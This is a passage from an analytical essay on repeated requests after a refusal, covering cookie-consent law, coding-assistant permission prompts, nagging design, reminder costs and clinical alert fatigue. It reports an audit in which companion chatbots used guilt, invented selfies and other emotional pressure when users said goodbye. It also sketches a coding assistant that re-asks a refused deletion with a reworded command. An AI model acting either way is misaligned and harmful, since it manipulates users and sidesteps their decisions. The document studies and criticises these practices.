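Regulators have mostly responded to repeated consent requests with waiting periods. In 2020, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended that websites remember refusals as well as acceptances, and described doing so for six months as good practice. Italy's authority, the Garante, adopted guidelines in 2021 under which a site should wait at least six months before showing the banner again. A site may ask sooner if it has significantly changed how it uses data, or if it cannot detect that the visitor has already answered, for instance because they deleted their cookies.

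The Italian waiting period starts when the banner appears. This matters because, if 68 percent of visitors close or ignore the banner and only 5.3 percent click "reject", a waiting period that started only with a click on "reject" would protect very few people.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets a longer limit for "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Article 5(2) requires them to get consent before they combine a person's data from different services, among other things. If the person refuses or later withdraws consent, the company may not repeat the request "for the same purpose more than once within a period of one year". Read literally, this would let a gatekeeper ask again the next morning, provided that it then kept quiet for the rest of the year. (The EU's Digital Services Act also deals with repeated requests, but leaves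 practices that the GDPR covers to the GDPR.)

Under California's privacy law, by contrast, a business may generally sell an adult's personal information until that person objects. Section 1798.135 of the state's Civil Code then requires the business to wait at least 12 months before asking them to reconsider. The state's regulations add an exception. If the person tries to use a service that depends on the sale, the business may tell them so and explain how to opt back in. This exception is sensible because the person's own action has raised the subject.

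In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an EU-wide six-month wait. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, prefers four months, and Germany wanted three. The table applies the 5 percent chance from the newspaper example to each period, counting the requests a site could make in the five years after a first refusal.

| Rule | Minimum wait | Repeat requests in five years | Readers out of 100 who accept at least once |
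|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | 12 months | 5 | 23 |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | one repeat a year | 5 | 23 |
| French and Italian guidance | 6 months | 10 | 40 |
| Commission's proposal for the EU | 6 months | 10 | 40 |
| Council's position | 4 months | 15 | 54 |
| Germany's preference | 3 months | 20 | 64 |

The figures in the last column are exaggerated, for the reason given earlier, but they show what the governments are arguing about. Even the German figure is much better than the figure for a site that asks every weekday, which would reach 64 readers in the first month.

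None of these periods comes from the experiments. Vance and colleagues found that attention recovers partly overnight, which suggests that a gap helps, but they didn't test gaps of several months. The reader's reasons for refusing also matter. Someone who refused tracking in January will probably have the same reasons in July, so the wait mainly limits how much a site can bother her. A wait is easier to justify as a chance to reconsider when relevant circumstances, such as savings or job offers, change in the meantime.

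### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's six-month wait is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's privacy and data laws. Its Article 88a would move the rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR and require websites to let visitors refuse with a single click. Article 88b would require websites to honour preferences sent by the visitor's browser, so the newspaper's reader could set hers once for every site.

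A waiting period limits how often each site can ask again after a refusal, while a browser signal reduces the total number of requests across sites. Suppose a user regularly visits 100 sites and always refuses. With a six-month wait, the sites could ask her 200 times a year in total, and with a four-month wait, 300 times. Each site would be following the rules, but she would have good reason to stop reading the requests. With a browser signal, she would answer once for all the sites and have a better chance of thinking about her answer.

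The signal still met opposition. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that publishers' and broadcasters' associations called the limits in both articles "disproportionate and unworkable", because they would make it harder for the media to ask for consent and so reduce digital revenue. The Commission had apparently tried to meet part of this concern. According to Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, publishers and media companies could have ignored the signal and asked for consent anyway. Heer also quotes Google's objection that Article 88b would tie the law to a "proven-failed architecture".

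An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed. Most websites ignored it, and they had no general legal duty to obey it. Article 88b would have created such a duty. California already requires businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid objection to the sale of data, and a 2025 state law requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

The Council dropped Article 88b on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* (Rijo, 2026). Germany and France were among the countries that opposed the signal. PPC Land reported that the privacy group noyb objected that Germany was calling for simpler rules while backing the removal of the one measure that would have simplified things for consumers.

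At that stage the governments still accepted a six-month wait. By October they had cut it to four months, and on 21 October their ambassadors agreed a negotiating position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a 179-page text that deletes both articles. Websites would still have to wait after a refusal, but they would not need consent for six listed purposes, including measuring the audience for advertisements matched only to the page. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany had also asked for exceptions letting sites ask again before the wait ended.

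As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the privacy rules, which noyb has analysed in its *Ranking*. The browser signal could still return, as 19 organisations have asked.

EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, had reservations about the Commission's original version. It accepted that making refusals last longer was a legitimate aim, but it wanted to keep the rules in the EU's older ePrivacy Directive, which protects people's devices as well as their data, and asked for tighter safeguards. The Council's text keeps the rules in that directive but leaves out the signal.

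The six exempt purposes also reduce requests, by removing the need to ask for consent. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 270 technical papers on privacy laws and concluded that there is a strong case for alternatives to "privacy self-management", which means leaving people to protect their own data through individual choices. A lawmaker who takes this view could allow harmless uses, ban harmful ones, and keep consent for cases where people's preferences differ. The hard part is deciding which uses are harmless. Rudl warns that the Council's list would remove some banners but also, in part, make it easier to track people.

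### When is it the same question?

The Commission's waiting period and the limit in the Digital Markets Act both cover new requests "for the same purpose". Lawyers writing in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* found the Commission's six-month rule convincing but wondered how authorities would interpret that phrase. They were less impressed by a companion rule against asking again while a consent is still valid, since companies have little reason to ask people who have already agreed.

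How soon a site can ask again after a refusal depends partly on what counts as a separate purpose. Bećirović and colleagues describe a standard advertising industry framework that divides data processing into eleven purposes. One is creating profiles for personalised advertising, another is using those profiles to select advertisements, and a third is using "limited data" to select advertising. The newspaper's reader would probably take all three to mean that advertisers will follow her around. But if each counts as a separate purpose, a site could ask her about one this week and another the next, and get through all eleven before the first waiting period ended.

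A site avoids this problem if it asks about all eleven purposes together and accepts one refusal for all of them. But companies can also add purposes. If the newspaper decides next spring to sell its readers' data to a company that trains AI models, that is clearly a new purpose, and its reader might well want to know. She would be less happy to be asked again if the newspaper had only renamed "personalised advertising" as "a more relevant experience".

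Defining purposes broadly spares the reader repeated requests, but it may also keep useful offers from her. If her refusal in January covered "any use of data", the newspaper could not offer to remember which articles she had finished, though she might have welcomed that.

The Omnibus negotiators have also considered repeated requests from individuals to companies. People have a right to ask companies for the data held about them, and some companies complain that a few individuals abuse it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, gives as an example of abuse someone who sends excessive numbers of "identical or largely similar" requests with the sole intent of causing harm, but adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. Under the draft, individuals therefore cannot make a request new by rewording it. Lawmakers could apply "largely similar"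 to companies' requests for consent as well.

The reason for the refusal might be a better test than the wording. The newspaper's reader refused because she does not want companies to build a profile of her. That reason covers any purpose that involves building or using a profile, whatever the newspaper calls it, but not a counter that stores her place in an article. However, the newspaper can't tell from a click on "reject" why she refused.

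Conversational assistants have an advantage here because users often give their reasons. The user with the resignation letter might say, "I've got a year's savings, so money isn't a problem." That answers the question about income and its rewordings, such as the one about rent. It doesn't answer whether the user's visa depends on the job, so a question about the visa would be new.

The 19 organisations want browser signals to bind "per controller and per purpose". The reader could then let her newspaper do something she refuses everywhere else. The new system would still depend on how each purpose is defined, so the wording of those definitions would matter just as much.

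### Permission requests in coding assistants

AI coding assistants edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask permission first. A single tool can produce as many requests in an afternoon as a person sees on the web in a week. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, normally asks before it changes a file or runs a command that could do damage. In October 2025 Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving. In March 2026 it reported that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's requests.

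A 93 percent approval rate could mean that programmers have stopped reading the requests, but it could also mean that they check each one carefully and 93 percent of the commands are harmless. To find out which, researchers would have to insert a harmful command among the ordinary ones and see how many programmers catch it. They would also need to compare how programmers respond to the fifth and the hundredth request of the day, as Vance and colleagues did with warnings over three weeks.

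Other figures from Anthropic suggest that programmers change how they supervise with experience. In February 2026 it reported that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have stopped answering approval requests while still watching the work. People who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave after ten, so practice may not fully explain the difference.

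Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of permission requests, in part by using a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the assistant can reach and lets it work within those limits without asking. In the company's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84 percent, so programmers could give each remaining request more thought. Like a list of exempt purposes for cookies, a sandbox allows actions judged harmless to go ahead without a request, but it also limits the damage if that judgment is wrong.

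Most permission requests don't repeat an earlier one, because each concerns a new action. But the "same purpose" problem returns when a programmer refuses a request. Suppose the assistant asks to delete a folder of old test results to free up space, and the programmer says no because she needs the results. The assistant then asks to run a different command that would empty the folder but leave it in place. Software that compares only the text of the commands would treat this as a new request, even though she would lose the results either way.

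## Apps and companion chatbots that repeat requests for the provider's benefit

Many apps ask for things that earn their makers money, such as permission to send notifications or ten more minutes of the user's time. When the user says no, the company has a financial reason to ask again, whether or not the user chose well. The maker of a coding assistant, by contrast, earns about the same whether a programmer approves a command or refuses it.

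### Nagging as a design pattern

Designers call an interface a "dark pattern" if it steers users into choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted a collection of these designs into five groups, one of which they named nagging. They defined it as "redirection of expected functionality that persists beyond one or more interactions", meaning that the app repeatedly interrupts what the user opened it to do.

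This definition depends on whether a request interrupts the user, not on whether the user has already refused it. It would cover an app that interrupts with a different advertisement every day, even if the user has never declined one. It would arguably exclude a line at the bottom of every screen offering a paid upgrade that the user has declined many times, because the user never has to click the line away.

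Deceptive Patterns' *Nagging*, an entry in an online catalogue of dark patterns, describes each interruption as "like a tax" on people who don't want to comply, because it uses up a little of their time and attention. As the interruptions add up, a user may decide that giving in takes less time and attention than continuing to refuse, even if it is against their interests.

The entry's example is Instagram, which in 2018 repeatedly asked users over several months to turn on notifications. Suppose Marta uses Instagram to look at her cousins' photos and doesn't want her phone buzzing at work. When she opens the app, a box asking her to turn on notifications covers the photos, with the buttons "OK" and "Not Now". She taps "Not Now", but a few days later the same box appears again.

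If the box appears twice a week and takes three seconds to dismiss, Marta spends about five minutes a year on it. But each time she answers, she has to weigh all the boxes still to come against the nuisance of notifications, and the words "Not Now" suggest that there will be many more. Because the box has no "Never" button, she can stop it only by tapping "OK" or giving up Instagram. If she taps "OK" because she is sick of the box, Instagram has got her agreement by wearing her down, and it records her as one more person who wanted notifications.

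Phone makers have partly solved this problem. An iPhone app can show the system's request for notifications only once, and a user who refuses can change her mind only in the phone's settings. Android stops showing an app's request for a permission after the user refuses it twice. But an app can first show a box of its own, and bring up the system's request only if the user taps "OK". The phone doesn't count refusals of the app's own box, so the company can show it as often as it likes.

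### What a charity's reminders cost

The figure of five minutes a year leaves out irritation, which is harder to measure. Damgaard and Gravert (2016) found a way to put a price on it in *The hidden costs of nudging*, which reports two field experiments with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity that raises money by email.

The first experiment involved about 17,000 people who had recently given to the charity. All of them got an email asking them to donate within ten days, and one group also got a reminder a week later. The reminder significantly increased both donations and the number of people who unsubscribed from the mailing list. A charity that counted only donations would have missed the rise in unsubscribes.

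People might unsubscribe because one email annoyed them or because they expect many more. The second experiment, with 43,000 previous donors, tested the latter explanation by changing one sentence. The control group read that the charity writes about once a month. Another group read that it would send only one email in the next three months. A third group read that in the following month an anonymous donor would add a gift for everyone on the list who gave.

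Fewer people unsubscribed when they expected fewer emails. The promise of the extra gift also seemed to keep people on the list, but that result was only marginally significant. Neither message changed how much people gave. In the journal version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude that people anticipate the annoyance of future emails, much as Marta anticipates the annoyance of being asked again when she reads "Not Now".

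To turn clicks on "unsubscribe" into money, Damgaard and Gravert built a model of a donor who sometimes forgets to give. Staying on the list brings reminders, which help the donor give when they want to, but each message also costs them some annoyance. Someone who unsubscribes reveals that, for them, the expected annoyance outweighs the chance of a useful reminder. In the model, a message changes the donor's wellbeing in that period by

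(1 − θ)d − Λ

where d is what giving is worth to the donor after its cost, θ is the chance that they would have remembered without the message, and Λ is the annoyance. The estimate for Λ was 12.95 Danish kroner, or $2.35.

If giving is worth $10 to someone who had a 60 percent chance of remembering anyway, the message leaves them 0.4 × 10 − 2.35 = $1.65 better off. If they had a 90 percent chance, it leaves them $1.35 worse off. Giving is worth nothing to someone who doesn't want to give, so they lose the full $2.35. Reminders therefore help people who forgot but leave people who had already decided worse off. A second question about income affects the user with the resignation letter in much the same way.

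Because few recipients donate in response to any one email, Damgaard and Gravert conclude that a reminder leaves potential donors worse off on average. The charity gained about $0.18 per potential donor, after subtracting later gifts lost from people who unsubscribed. Each person who gave nothing lost about 13 times that amount, so the reminder would do more good than harm only if a dollar did far more good in the charity's hands than in a donor's. Behavioral Scientist's later article on the experiments, *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, estimates that, over a donor's lifetime, the reminder cut the charity's total gains from the appeal by a third.

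The $2.35 estimate depends on the model and shouldn't be applied to other requests. It is high for an email that takes two seconds to delete, so much of it may be guilt at not giving. A request to turn on notifications doesn't make people feel guilty. The model also assumes that every message annoys a person equally. If people get used to the emails, the fifth bothers them less than the first, and if they get angrier, it bothers them more. An assistant's designer would want to know which happens, but the experiments weren't set up to test this.

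Unlike Marta, the charity's donors could also stop the requests without agreeing to them, because every email let them unsubscribe. The charity could therefore see their annoyance in the number of people who left. When agreeing is the only way to stop the requests, annoyed users may agree, and the company may mistake this for success.

### Chatbots that object to goodbye

Companion chatbots, such as Character.ai and Replika, are AI systems that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. These companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, so they usually benefit from longer conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

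In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations, even though they could have just closed the app. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and among the longest ones the rate passed 50 percent. The people who say goodbye are therefore often the most involved users, and their goodbye gives the company a clear signal that they have decided to stop.

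The researchers then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. The researchers recorded the replies to 1,200 goodbyes, and 37 percent used one of six kinds of emotional pressure. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others hinted that the user would miss something, such as a selfie the chatbot had supposedly taken that day, or described the chatbot holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose written into its charter), used none of these tactics. Unlike the other five apps, it also sold no premium add-ons at the time.

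Four experiments with 3,300 American adults tested whether the pressure works. Participants chatted with an AI companion and said goodbye, and the researchers measured how long they stayed and how many messages and words they wrote after different replies. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline is low, however, because most people who get an ordinary goodbye leave at once. If they send an average of one more message in every four conversations, for example, then 14 times as many is three and a half messages per conversation.

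De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Curious users wanted to know what the chatbot was about to say. Angry users were showing reactance, meaning that they objected to software that tried to keep them from leaving.

Reactance usually works against the person asking, as when a company presses customers to buy and loses the sale. But in a conversation, objecting takes time and words. A user who types "I told you I'm going, stop this" has sent another message, and a company that measures engagement by counting messages will count it as more engagement.

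### Whether staying longer means being persuaded

A longer conversation doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded the user to stay. Persuading someone means giving them a reason that changes their mind, and "You're leaving already?" contains no reason. The offer of a selfie comes closer to persuasion, since the user might really want to see it, but the chatbot could have made the offer ten minutes earlier and made it only once the user was leaving. If the picture is dull, or the promised secret turns out to be nothing, the user has stayed because of a false expectation, which Noggle would call a trick.

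Attrition doesn't describe most of it either. The audit recorded only one reply to each goodbye, and an angry user who stays to complain hasn't agreed to anything. Politeness is probably the closest thing to attrition in a single conversation. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a person's wish to leave can conflict with the ordinary manners of a farewell. Someone who answers "No, of course I'm not tired of you, but I have to sleep" may be replying only to end the conversation politely.

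If 37 percent of goodbyes meet with pressure to stay, a user who says goodnight every evening will face it about 11 times a month. Some users will probably learn to close the app without saying goodbye. Others may start setting aside five more minutes because staying is easier than feeling rude, which would mean the repeated pressure had worn them down. The experiments measured single conversations, so they can't show how many users respond in each way.

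In the final experiment, the replies that kept people longer also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. People reacted worst to coercive or needy language. This is good evidence that, on reflection, people did not endorse staying, since those who were glad to have stayed would have little reason to quit the app over it. A company could check more directly by letting users switch the farewell messages off. If the messages gave people good reasons to stay, most users would presumably leave them on.

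### Repeated requests in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 was the first EU law to address this kind of design by name. Article 25(1) forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces. Article 25(3)(b) lets the European Commission issue guidelines on how that ban applies to repeated requests for a choice the user has already made, "especially by presenting pop-ups that interfere with the user experience". Marta's box fits that description almost exactly.

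The ban applies only to online platforms, which are services that store what users post and spread it to the public. Instagram is one, but a charity's mailing list isn't, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public. Article 25(2) also excludes any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive, the EU's general consumer law from 2005, governs most of what a business does to win or keep a customer. Even Marta's box may therefore fall outside Article 25, because Instagram is a business and she is its customer.

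The 2005 directive bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, fax, email or other remote media. Lawyers could argue about whether a box inside an app counts as one. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, the Commission asked about nagging, among other practices, when it consulted on new rules. The publishers' associations EMMA and ENPA (2025) replied that existing law already covered nagging, and cited a recent ruling by a German higher regional court. They also argued that simply asking a customer to pay for something is a sale and not manipulation. That is true of the first request, but a reader who has closed the same subscription offer on 20 articles is objecting to the repetition.

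On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the substance of the old rules, including the list of banned practices. Article 10 adds a ban on manipulative interfaces that resembles Article 25. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would bind every trader with an online interface, so it would cover companion apps and online shops as well as platforms. Article 10(2) refers to Part III of Annex I, which lists practices that would be unfair in all circumstances.

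MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business*, an article from a maker of website software, describes a blacklist of ten prohibited patterns. One is persistently asking consumers to make a choice, or change it, "where that choice has already been made". Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the news outlet Euronews also counted ten, including nagging pop-ups.

The words about changing a choice cover a company that accepts a refusal and then asks the person to reconsider it. The blacklist would also make cases easier to prove. A regulator would only have to show that the company used a blacklisted practice, whereas a general ban requires it to show that a design is likely to manipulate people or distort their decisions.

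A regulator would still have to decide what "persistently" means. Two requests in a day might count, or ten in a year, whereas the proposed cookie consent rules set a waiting period in months. The Commission could make the list more precise without a new law, since Article 10(3) lets it add or modify entries. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

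The entry on repeated requests fits companion chatbots less well than Instagram. A user who says goodnight on Monday and again on Tuesday has made two choices, and the chatbot has challenged each one once. The entry on presenting a refusal to buy a product, or to continue its supply, as the wrong choice may fit better. "You're leaving already?" comes close to that, although a user who goes to bed isn't cancelling anything. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects from undue influence. So a chatbot that pressures people into staying could break the law even if they never spend any money.

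As of early December 2026, this is only a proposal. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission's impact assessment, the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm a year. That figure includes the value of people's lost time, so the Commission counts at least part of the nagging tax as harm.

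### Whether the off switch would become a cookie banner

The proposal would also require services to let users turn off addictive features. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, lists endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, misleading push notifications and "streaks", which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. For adults, these features would stay on until the user turned them off. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who presented the proposal, said that many adults like some of them, such as streaks for exercise or language learning, and that the option to turn them off must be very visible.

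Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the rule will produce another stupid cookie banner. People would have to choose which addictive features to accept before using a site or app. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the Parliament, objects that users shouldn't have to make these choices at all and wants the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, also thinks the proposal leaves too much to users.

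Van Sparrentak's worry is plausible if companies meet the "very visible" requirement with a full-screen question, because consent fatigue would soon set in if each of 50 apps asked one. But website owners keep asking about cookies because they need consent before they can track anyone. A company whose addictive features are already on has no such motive. It would rather users never thought about the switch, so it is more likely to hide it in a menu than to put it in a banner.

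Barley's version would bring back the company's motive to ask. If endless scrolling were off until the user turned it on, Instagram would have a strong reason to show Marta a box asking her to turn it on. If she said no, she would need the protection of the blacklist, which should at least stop the company from asking again every few days. Someone who turns a feature off under the Commission's version needs the same protection, since the company would like it back on. In both versions, the switch is much less useful without the rule against repeated requests. With that rule, off by default looks better for people who would never open a settings menu, though each app would ask at least one extra question.

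### The same requests with a kinder motive

The companies in these cases ask because they profit when users agree, but that motive may not explain everything wrong with the requests. To test this, suppose that Marta's box belongs to a health app with no advertising, run by a foundation that wants people to stay well. It asks her to turn on a daily reminder to take her blood pressure tablets. She keeps the tablets next to her toothbrush and never misses one, so she taps "Not Now", and the box comes back twice a week.

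The prompt takes up as much of her time as Instagram's did. She still can't refuse it permanently, and if she taps "OK" just to close the box, her agreement is no better evidence of what she wants than before. The charity experiments support this, because DanChurchAid was asking for a good cause and its reminders still left the people who gave nothing worse off.

Unlike Instagram, which was using Marta's weariness to make money, the foundation isn't using her for anything. People are right to mind being used, even when it harms them little. But the foundation's kinder box may insult her in a way that Instagram's didn't. Instagram's designers could think Marta perfectly capable of running her life and simply want her attention. The foundation keeps asking because it wants to help her, and by the fifth box it seems to doubt that she can manage her tablets. This is close to Tsai's complaint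 about reasons that people offer out of distrust. Marta might well find Instagram's box easier to forgive, since she never expected Instagram to have her interests at heart.

Motive also affects how often such requests get built. A team that looks only at how many users turn on notifications will tend to keep "Not Now" because it raises that number. Caring about Marta gives a team a reason to add a "Never" button. Flourish's clean record in the farewell audit is consistent with this, but it was only one app, and De Freitas and colleagues had picked it because they expected it to behave differently from the others.

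A kind motive can seem to justify more asking than it does. A reminder about tablets may be worth far more to the user than one about notifications, because missed tablets can lead to a stroke. In Damgaard and Gravert's formula this is a larger d, which can outweigh a lot of annoyance if the person is likely to forget. But the formula has no term for motive, so an insurance company that saves money when its customers avoid strokes could send the same reminder with the same justification. The reminder is worth nothing to Marta, whoever sends it, because she never forgets.

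Often nobody can tell whether a prompt is meant to help the user or the provider. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber showed drivers a message when they tried to log off. The app told one driver that he was $10 short of earning $330 that day and asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline. He may have been glad to know, but Uber also needs drivers on the road, and it could find a similar target just above any driver's earnings.

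Conversational assistants raise the same difficulty. An assistant that asks "Before you go, have you thought about the rent?" may be looking after the user, but the question also keeps the conversation going. The user can't tell which purpose the designers had in mind, and the designers may have had both. Profit is an unlikely explanation when Claude tells people to go to bed, since its maker presumably loses usage if they listen. That may make the advice less suspicious, but someone who has already said they are staying up still has to answer it again.

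MainWP's version of the blacklist entry on repeated requests doesn't mention motive either. If a shop's AI assistant asked a customer for the third time whether she really wanted to buy an expensive camera on credit, it would be pressing her to change a choice she had already made, and the shop could be breaking the law by trying to talk her out of a purchase.

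## Ignored alerts and second requests in medicine

Repeating a message in medicine has mixed results, even though the person repeating it is usually trying to protect a patient and often knows more than the listener. Doctors dismiss most of the alerts their computers show them, while many parents who hesitate over a vaccine agree when the doctor recommends it a second time.

### Alerts that doctors override

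When a doctor opens a patient's electronic record or writes a prescription, software can check the record and show an alert. A drug alert might appear when two medicines interact badly, and a reminder might appear when the patient is due for a vaccine. In most systems the doctor can override the alert, which means dismissing it and carrying on.

Suppose Mr. Hale, who is 70, sees Dr. Adeyemi about his knee. Her software reminds her that he is due for a flu vaccine. He says he had it at a pharmacy last week, so she overrides the reminder. The software has no record of that vaccination, so it shows her the same reminder when he comes back two weeks later.

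Overrides like hers are common. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of drug-interaction alerts. Many of these overrides are correct, for instance because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. In studies that judged the overrides, the share found inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. Only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at what happened to patients.

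Researchers often blame ignored alerts on "alert fatigue" but rarely say how to recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They suggest measuring it as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. By that standard, a doctor who has overridden 80 percent of her alerts since her first day isn't fatigued, and the alerts may be of no use to her.

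*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) has the most detailed figures on repetition. It covers nearly 1.3 million reminders and about 326,000 drug alerts, drawn from three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The median clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same alert about the same patient that year.

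Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30 percent fall in the share of reminders that clinicians accepted. On this pattern, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of her reminders when she sees three per visit would accept 14 percent when she sees four and just under 10 percent when she sees five. The total she accepts would also fall, from 0.6 reminders per visit with three to 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five. Repeats also had a separate effect, as each rise of five percentage points in their share of reminders was associated with a 10 percent fall in acceptance.

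These figures compare clinicians with one another. Ancker and colleagues did not test the effect of adding reminders. They adjusted for how ill each clinician's patients were, but clinicians who see many reminders may differ in other ways.

In the same study, clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode it again 87.9 percent of the time when it came back, so about one repeat in eight succeeded. Some of those repeats may have been useful. Dr. Adeyemi might dismiss a reminder about cancer screening because Mr. Hale is in pain, then act on it when he returns feeling better. For drug alerts, the repeat override rate was 99.9 percent, so about one repeat in a thousand succeeded. A doctor who has decided that two drugs are safe together for a particular patient rarely changes her mind because the same alert appears at the next prescription.

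### Overload, habituation or a decision already made

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for ignored alerts. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The second is habituation, which they call desensitization. It is the same weakening of attention that Vance and colleagues found with security warnings. Overload would call for showing fewer alerts, whereas a hospital could address habituation by changing how the alerts look without reducing their number.

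Under the habituation theory, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and then less and less. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found this pattern in only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Even that decline probably had another cause, since more patients have already been vaccinated elsewhere as the flu season goes on. The evidence fits overload better, although busyness alone didn't seem to matter, since clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts.

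Six reminders are not many, and the clinicians who received them already saw thousands of alerts a year. Any who had stopped paying attention to reminders in general would have ignored a new one from the start, leaving the acceptance rate little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result. In that study, alerts asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

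However, doctors don't always tire of an alert, even over several years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted 60 percent of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024. Acceptance depended much more on whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians accepted only 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had, and 96 percent (912 of 949) of the rest.

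That difference suggests a third explanation, which is that the doctor has read the alert and already has an answer to it. If a patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble, the doctor may reasonably think the warning adds little. Dr. Adeyemi is in the same position with the flu reminder. She has information that the software lacks and no way to enter it. She isn't overloaded by the reminder and still notices it, so changing its colour would only make her read it again before dismissing it.

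This explanation also fits the 87.9 percent figure. A clinician with a good reason to override a reminder in March usually still has that reason in May. But Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each of more than a million alerts was appropriate, so they can't say how many of the repeated overrides were justified.

### Alternatives to showing the alert again

A hospital that wants doctors to take an alert seriously can make it harder to dismiss instead of repeating it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts about questionable prescriptions into three levels. Low-level reminders stopped 1 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent and mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent. The levels covered different problems, so severity may explain some of the gap, but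 the mandatory alerts probably also worked because doctors couldn't click past them. A hospital can justify this because the patient bears the risk of the doctor's mistake, but an assistant that refused to write a resignation letter would be blocking a choice about the user's own life.

Timing also affects how staff respond to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One said they open a chart with a specific goal in mind, and updating the patient's resuscitation status isn't a priority at that moment. They might have welcomed the request later.

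Software can also let the doctor decide when an alert should return. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it in 59.6 percent of cases and chose "Remind me next visit" in another 14.6 percent. A reminder the doctor has asked for isn't nagging, and a user with a resignation letter could likewise ask the assistant to bring up the rent again on Friday.

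### When the doctor recommends the vaccine again

When a parent hesitates over a vaccine, the second recommendation comes from a person, who can find out about the worry and respond to it. For *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013) filmed 111 check-ups of children aged 1 to 19 months in the Seattle area. They deliberately recruited many parents with doubts about vaccines, who made up half the sample.

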